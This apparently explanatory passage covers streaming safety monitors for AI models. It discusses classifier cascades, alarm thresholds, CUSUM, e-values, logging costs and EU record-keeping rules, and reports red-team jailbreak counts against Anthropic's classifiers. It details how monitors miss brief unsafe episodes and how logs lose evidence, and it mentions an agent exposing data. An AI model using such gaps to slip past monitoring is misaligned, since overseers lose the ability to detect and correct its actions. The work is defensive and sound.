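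FreoStream checks text in two stages. The first is a retrained version of the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard model. If it flags a token, the second stage predicts a summary of how the text will continue, reasons about the text and the prediction together, and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. FreoStream stops the model only if both stages classify the text as unsafe. Wang, Shen and colleagues give the example of the word "overdose", which might cause a token-level monitor to stop an answer about preventing overdoses.

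They tested the system on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and used another language model to judge whether an answer had been wrongly refused or an attack had succeeded. The second stage reduced wrongful refusals from an average of 28.71% to 7.20%. The share of successful attacks rose only slightly, from 12.03% to 12.51%, and the whole increase came from one of the four types of attack.

The second stage's reasoning delays the verdict. If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, the verdict takes two seconds, and a model that keeps writing at 50 tokens a second adds another 100 tokens in that time. FreoStream runs the second stage in parallel, so the program must either hold those tokens back, which the user sees as a pause, or show them and risk exposing the passage that the first stage had correctly flagged. The pause is better for requests where a few words could do serious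 harm.

The program can also discard the flagged sentence and have the model write another, rather than end the answer. Yu and colleagues designed SentGuard to allow revision as well as blocking. Revision makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it only works if the user has not yet seen the discarded sentence.

### Reading the answer with the question

A classifier checking a partial answer lacks the words still to come, and it may also lack the user's prompt. An answer such as "Yes, the second one" cannot be judged safe or unsafe without the question. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, so the answer classifier could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together.

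Cunningham and colleagues replaced this pair with an exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone. Once the model starts to answer, the classifier evaluates the new tokens in batches, each time with the prompt and the earlier part of the answer as context. Caching lets it reuse its processing of the earlier text. For the exchange classifier, they used the earlier system's prompt classifier without training it specifically for the new task.

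To compare the systems, Anthropic asked testers to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each scored as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half as many per query.

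The comparison rests on a small number of vulnerabilities. At the earlier system's rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about 4.2 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, there would be about a 21% chance of finding two or fewer at that rate. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues do not think this affected the comparison much.

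Testers also needed more time to defeat the exchange classifier. In the earlier system, they found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. These figures don't measure how many words of a harmful answer appeared before a stop, but they suggest that a monitor is harder to evade when it can see the question. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than the system it replaced, and Anthropic later put less compute-intensive classifiers in front of it.

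## Where should the alarm threshold lie when a monitor looks many times?

A streaming monitor compares a score with its threshold at every token or batch, so a long answer gives it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. Call each comparison a look. If a safe look has a probability p of crossing the threshold, and looks are independent, then over n looks

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

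If each safe token has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a safe answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of setting off an alarm. To lower that chance to 1%, the engineer has to raise the threshold until only one safe token in 100,000 crosses it, but the monitor then misses more unsafe tokens.

A false-alarm rate means little unless its unit is stated, such as a single look or a whole task. If each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten independent looks has a 40.1% chance of at least one. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the rate should apply to whatever a reviewer has to deal with, such as a whole task.

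### What correlation changes

Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so looks are rarely independent. Gao notes that, whatever the dependence, if each of n looks has rate p, the rate for the whole task lies between p and np, capped at 100%. For 1,000 looks at 0.1% each, the rate for the task could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of adjacent tokens for a monitor that looks for false statements in generated text. The correlation took about 22 tokens to fade. As a rough model, suppose scores came in blocks of 22 identical values. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then contain only about 45 independent looks, and its chance of a false alarm would be 4.4% instead of 63%. The average number of safe tokens above the threshold would still be one per answer, but they would be concentrated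 in fewer answers.

Correlation also makes repeated looks at an unsafe passage less useful. If the monitor misses the first unsafe token, it will probably miss the next few as well. The 99.97% detection rate calculated earlier for five checks of a robot would be much lower if the misses tended to occur together.

An engineer who doesn't know how the scores are correlated can divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of looks. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) includes this method, the Bonferroni correction, among its ways of monitoring image generators. The correction works however the scores depend on each other, but it sets the threshold higher than necessary when neighbouring scores are similar.

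### CUSUM

If one look provides only weak evidence, a monitor can add up the evidence from several. The best-known way to do this is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the standard form. Let f₀(x) be the probability of a reading x in safe operation and f₁(x) its probability in unsafe operation. The evidence from the reading is

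ℓ(x) = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

A reading that is 7.4 times as likely in unsafe operation adds 2, and one that is 7.4 times as likely in safe operation subtracts 2. The running total is

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + ℓ(x(t))), with W(0) = 0

and the monitor raises an alarm when W(t) reaches a threshold b. In this example, steps 4 to 6 are unsafe:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
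| Evidence | −2 | +1 | −3 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total W | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The total never falls below zero. If it could, a long safe period would make it very negative, and later unsafe steps would have to make up that deficit before they could cause an alarm.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, states the usual guarantee that with an alarm threshold of ln γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ steps. For a million steps, the threshold is about 13.8. If each unsafe step adds 2 to the CUSUM total on average, detection takes about seven steps. An unsafe episode of three steps raises the total to about 6, which is below the threshold, and the safe steps that follow bring it back to zero.

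Some three-step episodes will trigger an alarm because the evidence varies. Suppose the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an unsafe step raises their mean by 2. The evidence from each unsafe step then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a three-step episode that starts from W = 0 has about a 1% chance of reaching 13.8.

A threshold of 6 would catch about half of these episodes, but the guaranteed time between false alarms would fall from a million steps to about 400. Even a million steps is short for a company whose agents make 10,000 runs a day with 1,000 monitored steps in each, which comes to ten million steps a day.

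Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms must be very rare. Xie and colleagues give that minimum as roughly ln γ divided by the average evidence per unsafe step, which is again about seven steps in the example. To detect a lasting change much sooner, the engineer must accept more false alarms or find a signal that provides more evidence per step.

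### Why the classical theory assumes a lasting change

Lorden's result concerns average delay, which is a sensible measure if the condition continues until someone intervenes. For example, a worn machine tool keeps producing faulty parts until someone replaces it, so an alarm will come eventually and only the delay matters. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) describes the classical theory as mainly concerned with this kind of case, in which a single change occurs at an unknown time and persists.

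A high threshold can work well for detecting lasting changes. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM on models that predict patients' medical risks, using 48 runs of 40 successive data windows, each with an artificial shift at window 20. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and detected shifts only from 41 to 38, but it raised the median delay from zero to two windows. That delay would be too long for a shift that lasted only one window.

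CUSUM also suits harm that builds up slowly. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it to add up risk over the turns of a conversation, because a user can lead a model towards a forbidden answer in small steps without writing any message that looks dangerous on its own.

If an episode lasts three steps, a rule with an average detection delay of seven steps will often raise no alarm. Average delay doesn't account for missed episodes because they have no delay to average.

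### Detecting a change that ends

*Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) defines a transient change as one where readings switch to a different distribution and later return to the original. The aim is to limit the probability of missing a change of a given length, rather than the average detection delay. Blaise Kévin Guépié, Lionel Fillatre and Igor Nikiforov studied this problem in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, which later papers such as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) cite.

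Their line of work led to a CUSUM confined to a sliding window. Nikiforov and three other researchers, in a later paper, explain that a simpler rule performs equally well when false alarms are very rare (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*). It adds up the evidence from the last L steps and raises an alarm if

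ℓ(x(t − L + 1)) + … + ℓ(x(t)) ≥ a

where a is the threshold. This is the rolling mean from the probes for long prompts, with evidence in place of raw scores.

The table shows how well such a window can perform if its length exactly matches the episode's. The readings are the same as before, with unsafe steps adding 2 on average.

| False alarms per look | Catches a 1-step episode | Catches a 3-step episode | Catches a 7-step episode |
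|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.8% | 64.6% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% | 39.9% | 94.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 9.9% | 70.5% |

No other test of the same readings could do better at these false-alarm rates. It detects a three-step episode 9.9% of the time, compared with about 1% for CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8. Part of the difference arises because CUSUM's guarantee is conservative, so its actual false-alarm rate is below one in a million.

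In practice, nobody knows how long the next episode will last. Tartakovsky and colleagues simulated changes of random length, using the same readings and allowing a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any 20 steps. They proved that the best rule for such changes is a modified CUSUM that discounts its evidence a little at each step, because the change may already have ended. When changes lasted 20 steps on average, this rule caught 78% of them before they ended, and the simple window caught 64%. The figures were 61% and 50% for an average of 10 steps, and 37% and 35% for an average of five. The simple window did better when all changes had the same known length. It also has the advantage that the engineer does not need to know how strong the signal will be.

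Tartakovsky and colleagues limit the chance of a false alarm within a short period because a long average time between false alarms can be misleading. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm on its first day in half of installations, and after 20 years in the other half, averages about ten years.

Tajer and Heydari allow for several episodes and count an alarm as a success only if it comes within the first few steps of one of them. If the alarm must come at the first step, the best rule is to compare each reading with a fixed threshold and ignore earlier readings. With a longer deadline, the best rule on average combines recent evidence and adjusts its threshold to the latest readings. Their proof requires every episode to last at least as long as the deadline. It also requires independent readings with known distributions, but token scores with a correlation of 0.94 are far from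 independent.

Itkin's results show how hard the problem is with real text. He tested monitors on 2,700 responses in which people had marked the false passages, which averaged about 11 tokens. He set each monitor's threshold to allow an average of one false alarm per 100 safe tokens, or roughly one per response. Even with that many false alarms allowed, CUSUM with scores from a small neural network caught only 24% of the first false passages, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens, about the length of a passage. A linear monitor without accumulation caught 31%, but its average delay was 30.8 tokens, so many of its alarms probably came after the passage had ended.

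Most of the gain in speed came from better scores. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one cut the delay from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier cut it by another 4.5. In the three-step example, a signal that added 5 per unsafe step instead of 2 would total 15, enough for an alarm even at a threshold of 13.8.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Ordinary significance tests assume that someone decides in advance when to look at the data. *Who Drifted* (2026) evaluates a monitor that instead repeats such a test on recent data at every look. In two sets of data streams without drift, it raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of streams. A method based on e-values did so in 3%.

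An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the run is safe. It is like the payout from a bet of 1 against the run's safety, at odds that are fair if the run is safe. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that multiplies the e-values from successive steps. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product for a safe run ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, a safe run therefore has at most a 1% chance of triggering it, however long the run lasts and however often the monitor looks.

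A simple product detects brief episodes poorly because it lacks CUSUM's floor at zero. In the running example, a safe step lowers the logarithm of the product by 2 on average. After 50 safe steps the logarithm is about −100, and it would take about 53 unsafe steps to raise the product itself to 100.

One remedy is to divide the initial stake among all the steps at which an episode might begin. With 1,000 possible starting points, each gets a stake of 1/1,000, which has to grow by a factor of 100,000 to trigger an alarm. That requires evidence of ln 100,000, or 11.5, which takes about six unsafe steps to accumulate. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes detectors that likewise combine evidence from many possible starting times. These detectors avoid carrying over losses from the safe period, but they would still usually miss an episode of three steps.

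*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies e-values to AI agents. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step of a run, and E-valuator estimates how much more likely that sequence of scores would be in a run that ends in failure than in one that ends in success. If the estimate were exact, a threshold of 1/α would keep the false-alarm guarantee. But the estimate comes from a classifier trained on past runs and may be inexact, so the paper also offers a second version, which sets the threshold from the highest estimates observed in successful runs.

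### Setting the threshold from safe runs

The same idea works without e-values. The engineer applies the monitor to a set of safe runs, records the most suspicious score in each, and chooses a threshold that few of these scores exceed. Correlation between scores within a run needs no special treatment, because each run contributes only one number.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two ways to choose the threshold, both forms of risk control. Conformal risk control (CRC) keeps the false-alarm rate below a limit ε on average over the sets of runs that the engineer might have collected. If k of n safe runs would set off an alarm, the condition is

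(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 100 safe runs and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 4. The second method, UCB (upper confidence bound), keeps the rate below the limit with high confidence, such as 95%, and needs a stricter threshold. Gao's version of such a guarantee allows only one of 100 safe cases to exceed the threshold.

Gao calculates that guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence also requires at least 59 independent safe cases. With fewer, the procedure sets no finite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened in one of Gao's tests, which had only 23 safe cases. The resulting false-alarm rate of zero does not measure the monitor's quality.

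Both methods rely on future runs resembling the ones used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but two of the monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Another probe ranked runs well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

An engineer can instead limit the share of unsafe runs that the monitor misses, though this produces more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems, and the missed share stayed within the limit. For brief episodes, the unsafe runs used for calibration would have to contain equally brief ones, because a threshold that catches 95% of long unsafe passages may catch a smaller share of short ones.

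### A single threshold against e-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues compared these simple thresholds with e-valuator on the same scores. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold, and the alarm then stays on.

In the first task, two language models attempted problems from MATH, a standard set of math problems, and a verifier scored each step of their reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The second task used conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model, with a score after every turn. The third used FineHarm, a set of single exchanges with a score at every token.

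Nearly all the monitors stayed within the false-alarm limit as the researchers varied it. Only the version of e-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded it, at limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, as one might expect when the e-values are only estimates. On the mathematical problems, the e-valuators detected somewhat more of the wrong solutions than the simple thresholds did, but much later, since the simple thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through.

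Schirmer and colleagues present most of the rates as curves. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the paper, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives approximate figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%:

| Task | Detected by CRC | Detected by e-valuator | Average alarm, CRC | Average alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
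| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On the harmful conversations, CRC looks twice as fast partly because the average leaves out the conversations it missed, which may have been the ones where the evidence came late. A 20% limit on false alarms is also very loose, since a company with 10,000 safe runs a day could expect up to 2,000 of them.

In Sadhuka and colleagues' tests on six datasets, by contrast, e-valuator detected more failures than a threshold on the raw scores and ended failed runs earlier. Together, the two studies don't show which method is better in general. The quality of the scores seems to matter more than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with the language model's own confidence in its words, detection of Mistral's errors fell from over 90% to about 50% at a limit of around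 30%.

Neither study tests for brief episodes. In the mathematical task, a solution counts as unsafe if its final answer is wrong, so the error persists to the end. If the model makes a mistake and corrects it two lines later, the solution counts as safe, and an alarm at the mistake counts as a false alarm. The label for harmful conversations likewise applies to the whole conversation. Alarm times are measured as fractions of the full text, not as delays from the start of the error. A threshold that reacts to a single score could catch a brief episode, but these results don't show how often it would.

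### Persistence rules

Many monitors reduce false alarms with a persistence rule, which requires k looks in a row above the threshold (two in the StreamGuard test). In the next table, looks are independent, and a safe look crosses the threshold 1% of the time and an unsafe look 90% of the time. The last column shows the share of false passages with fewer than k tokens, calculated from Itkin's finding that a false token is followed by another with a probability of 0.907.

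| Looks in a row (k) | False alarm in 1,000 safe looks | Catches a 3-look episode | Catches a 10-look episode | False passages shorter than k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 89.1% | over 99.9% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 72.9% | 99.5% | 17.7% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | about 0% | 88.6% | 32.3% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | about 0% | 34.9% | 58.5% |

Requiring three high scores in a row to raise an alarm, instead of one, almost eliminates false alarms and still catches most episodes that last three looks. A monitor that requires five cannot detect those episodes, and a better classifier would not help, because even a perfect one would produce only three high scores in a row.

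The figures in the false-alarm column are too low when scores are correlated. If one stray crossing is followed by another 80% of the time, the chance that three consecutive looks all cross the threshold is 1% × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%, rather than the 0.0001% expected if scores were independent. The rule then misses just as many short episodes but removes far fewer false alarms.

Rules based on time also miss brief unsafe conditions, as the two-second tolerance did with the private file. They have no benefit in that case, because the sharing setting is either private or public and has no noise to filter out.

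Persistence rules are more useful when scores are noisy and an isolated error does no harm, as in the industrial systems that Kaakai and Raffi describe. Even then, a monitor can log every crossing and alert an operator only after three in a row, so that a later review can still find the shorter episodes.

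## What does it cost to check or record everything?

To catch every brief episode, a company has to score every token and record every event. Scoring takes computing power, and records take up storage and often contain private data. Since 2025, engineers have greatly reduced the computing power that scoring takes by using a lightweight monitor to select what a more demanding one examines. The storage a record needs and the privacy risk it creates depend mostly on what goes into it.

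### The cost of a cascade

In a two-stage cascade, a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious items to a costlier one. If the first stage costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost per item is

cost = c₁ + q × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade for Claude from two language models. The first cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking c₂ as 1, the cost is

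1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.433

The cascade therefore costs less than half as much as running the second model on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost (0.333 / 0.433), so passing half as much traffic to the second model would save only 12%.

An activation probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In their final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes on about 5.5% to a language model. The formula gives a drop in computation from 0.433 to about 0.055, a factor of 7.9, which agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

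### Anthropic's savings and their baselines

The published figures for Anthropic's safeguards use different baselines, so they are easy to confuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, which used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

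Cunningham and colleagues instead compare systems with each other. They set the cost of their own version of the two-classifier system at 100:

| System | Computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

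Their claim of a 40-fold saving compares the last system with the exchange classifier. Compared with the two-classifier system, the saving is about 29-fold.

None of these costs is a share of the cost of running Claude. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that the overhead fell from 23% to about 1%. Multiplying 23.7% by 3.5% gives 0.8%, which is close to their figure, but this assumes that both versions of the two-classifier system added the same percentage to the cost of the models they guarded. The two versions used different classifiers and guarded different models, so 1% is only a rough estimate.

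The refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show a nearly eightfold improvement. The first is an increase in refusals in a sample of conversations, and the second is the share of queries that the new system flagged during a month of production traffic. In the table, which comes from a single study, the rate falls only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

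The savings did not visibly weaken the protection. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 queries to the earlier cascade of two language models. At the earlier rate, testers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The results therefore don't establish that the final system is better.

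### What a cascade misses

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that a monitor catches. If only the second stage can raise an alarm,

recall = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the first stage's recall and r₂ is the second stage's recall on the unsafe cases it receives. If both are 90%, the cascade catches 81%. Even a perfect second stage could only raise this to 90%. A first stage that averages its scores over a 900,000-token prompt would therefore keep a 20-token harmful request from ever reaching a model that might recognise it.

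The value of r₂ depends on whether the two stages miss the same cases. Suppose each stage on its own would catch 90% of all unsafe cases. The cascade catches 90% if both stages miss the same 10%, but only 80% if they miss entirely different cases.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than the scores of two language-model classifiers. This lower agreement is useful when a system averages the scores, because each monitor can correct the other's errors. Their final system averages the scores for every exchange the probe passes on, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The lower agreement would cause more misses in a cascade that requires both stages to flag a case separately.

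Lowering the first stage's threshold can raise recall with relatively little extra computation, because a false alarm there leads only to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold in the cascade of two language models so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests.

Kramár and colleagues give their Gemini probe two thresholds. Their cascade dismisses prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the ones in between to a language model. Suppose 70 of 100 attacks score above the upper threshold, 20 fall between the two and 10 fall below. If the language model catches 90% of those 20, the cascade catches 70 + 18 = 88 attacks, a recall of 88%. The drawback is that no second monitor checks false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

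Kramár and colleagues report that, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. They also report consulting the language model on about 8% of prompts, which would mean about one-twelfth of the cost if all prompts cost the same to check. The two figures may describe different settings, or the prompts that reached Flash may have been shorter than average. When prompts range from one sentence to 900,000 tokens, q in the cost formula has to be closer to the share of tokens sent to the second stage than to the share of prompts.

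Beyond a certain point, having the language model check more often raised the error rate. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave worse results than Flash at every level of spending. But the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so these rankings are uncertain.

### A thousand monitors at once

A single probe takes little compute, but a company may want hundreds of them, one for each unsafe condition. Spanioli and David ran up to 1,000 monitors alongside a language model on one graphics processor. With 1,000 of their small logical rules running, the model kept 97–98% of its normal throughput, and the monitors stored about one kilobyte per request.

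Other designs had much higher overhead when they also read every layer and token. With small neural networks or probes that calculate thousands of features, throughput fell to 66–81% of normal, and the monitors stored 439–588 kilobytes per request. Some of the monitors were synthetic or had random weights, so the results measure overhead but not accuracy. Spanioli and David have not tested their rules on live agents.

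The logical rules use few computing resources partly because they store little data. For some features, a rule needs only one latched bit, which records that the feature has appeared but not when.

### Random review of unflagged traffic

A company can also send some of the traffic that the first stage did not flag to the second stage. Suppose again that each stage catches 90% of the unsafe cases it receives, and that the company picks 5% of the unflagged traffic at random. The extra checks catch

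10% × 5% × 90% = 0.45%

of all unsafe cases, raising recall from 81% to 81.45%. In the cascade of two language models, where 90% of traffic is unflagged, they would raise the cost from 0.433 to 0.478, or by about 10%. Spending the same amount on a lower first-stage threshold would probably catch more.

Random review is mainly useful for estimating how many unsafe runs the first stage misses. Alarm counts cannot provide this estimate, because a first stage that misses five unsafe runs a day may raise as many alarms as one that misses 500.

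Suppose the first stage passes on 1,000 of a company's 10,000 daily runs and misses five unsafe ones each day. Reviewing a random 5% of the other 9,000 means checking 450 runs a day. If the review catches 90% of the unsafe runs it samples, each missed run has a 4.5% chance of detection, so in 30 days the review will find about seven of the 150 missed runs. Dividing seven by 0.045 gives an estimate of 156 missed runs, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 320. If the review finds nothing all month, the first stage could still have missed as many as 67 unsafe runs.

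The 90% assumption is probably too optimistic, because runs that the first stage misses may also be harder for the second to recognise. Human review of part of the sample would test this. The reviewers need a record of the whole run, not just the final sharing setting.

### What a log preserves of 40 seconds

The table compares what a later investigator could learn about the public file from four kinds of record.

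| Record | What the investigator can recover | What the investigator cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full log of every call, with times and approvals | Both changes of setting, at 10:14:05 and 10:14:45, and the steps around them | Anything outside the log, such as who opened the file |
| Full traces of a random 1% of runs | The same details, with a probability of 1% | Everything, with a probability of 99% |
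| Summary of each run | Whatever its designer chose to include, such as "public once, for 40 seconds" | The surrounding steps, and any condition the designer did not think of |
| Five-minute buffer, saved only after an alarm | The same details as a full log, if the alarm comes in time | Everything, if the alarm comes too late or never comes |

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractical for a bank to retain and process every model call, reasoning step, tool call and interaction between agents. They give no storage figures, and the storage needed depends on the size of each entry. If a company has 10,000 runs a day with 1,000 steps in each, and each step's entry takes one kilobyte, enough for the call, the time and the resulting setting, the log grows by 10 gigabytes a day. Six months of logs would take about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

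If each entry also repeats the 50,000 tokens the model read before that step, the log grows by about two terabytes a day, at four bytes per token. Storing only the new text at each step avoids most of this growth. Srikumar and Nguyen likewise recommend choosing a suitable level of detail instead of recording everything.

One recommendation is to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily than low-stakes ones. This saves money, but it relies on someone recognising the risk in advance. For example, an agent that converts files might seem low-risk even though it could make a private file public.

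Sampling individual events works better for incidents that leave many records. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers may log one packet in every 1,000. An intrusion that sends 10,000 packets will almost certainly leave at least one in the log. The file exposure involves only two changes of setting, so a log that keeps one event in 1,000 has a 0.2% chance of containing at least one of them and a one-in-a-million chance of containing both. An investigator would need both to calculate how long the exposure lasted. Keeping complete traces of a few runs is therefore better than keeping scattered events from all of them.

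The program could summarize brief episodes in very little space by storing, for each condition, the time it first occurred, the number of episodes, their total length and the length of the longest. This would be enough to distinguish one 40-second exposure from 40 one-second exposures. A summary written by a language model at the end of the run is less reliable, because it may report only that the conversion succeeded and that the file is private.

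A buffer keeps the most recent events and overwrites the oldest. If a monitor detects the exposure at 10:14:05, a five-minute buffer contains everything since 10:09:05, and the program should keep recording to capture the end of the episode. But if the first warning is a complaint at 10:20, the buffer goes back only to 10:15, and the whole episode has been overwritten. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A five-minute buffer saved at that point would not show how the exposure began.

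Buffers also prevent later review of missed cases, because an episode that triggers no alarm leaves no record. A company that relies on buffers needs to save some unflagged runs as well.

### State that nobody wrote down

An investigator can reconstruct some unrecorded information. For example, they can work out the sharing setting at 10:14:30 from the changes before and after it. They can also recover the model's activations by running the text through the model again, if the company has kept the exact tokens and the same version of the model.

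Storing the activations from all layers of a model like Gemma 3 27B would take about 377 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, nearly 100,000 times as much as storing the text. Cunningham and colleagues recompute activations when they train their probes because moving them to storage takes much longer than generating them again.

Other information is lost for good. If the agent read a web page that has since changed, running the model again will not restore the original. If the storage service kept no access log, the company may never learn whether a stranger opened the file. Evidence that does exist may be split between organisations. The company might have the tool calls, while the model's provider has the prompts and the storage service has the list of visitors. Srikumar and Nguyen consider this a separate obstacle from cost, because the organisations don't share their data.

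Logs also tend to leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work involving both people and AI, and that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the file example, a log might show that the owner approved the conversion at 10:13, but not whether the owner knew the file would become public.

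### Privacy and retention

A full log can leak the private file again if it contains the file's text or a working link, because anyone who can read the log can then access the same information as the stranger. In this case, the company could record the file's identifier, the setting, the time and the approval, without the contents. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agent logs that specifies from the start what companies record, who can read it and how long they keep it.

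The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I. An agent that only converts files would probably not qualify. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the provision, states that the logs must help people monitor the system in operation and identify situations that may present a risk.

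These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Logging requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of *Article 12*.

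The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A daily snapshot and a log of every change are both automatic records, but only the log would reveal a 40-second exposure, so it serves the purpose of Article 12 better.

In the pre-amendment copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. *Record-Keeping*, a draft guide by the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

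The amendments also let the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, order operators to retain data it needs to check compliance. Such an order cannot restore data that a buffer has already overwritten. The AI Office has five years from the date of an infringement to impose a fine, but a provider that keeps its logs for only six months may have deleted the only evidence of a 40-second episode by then.

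## How soon must an alarm come to prevent harm?

An alarm prevents harm only if there is still time to act on it, which depends on how quickly harm follows the unsafe condition and how long the response takes. A log can reveal a 40-second exposure months later, but by then it is usually too late to prevent the damage.

### The time budget

Four things take time after an unsafe episode begins: the wait until the monitor's next check, the computing for that check, the review of the alarm, and the action that removes the danger. If the harm would occur a time H after the start of the episode, preventing it requires

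wait + computing + review + action < H

Detection delay includes only waiting and computing time, so the response can be slow even when a monitor's detection delay is short.

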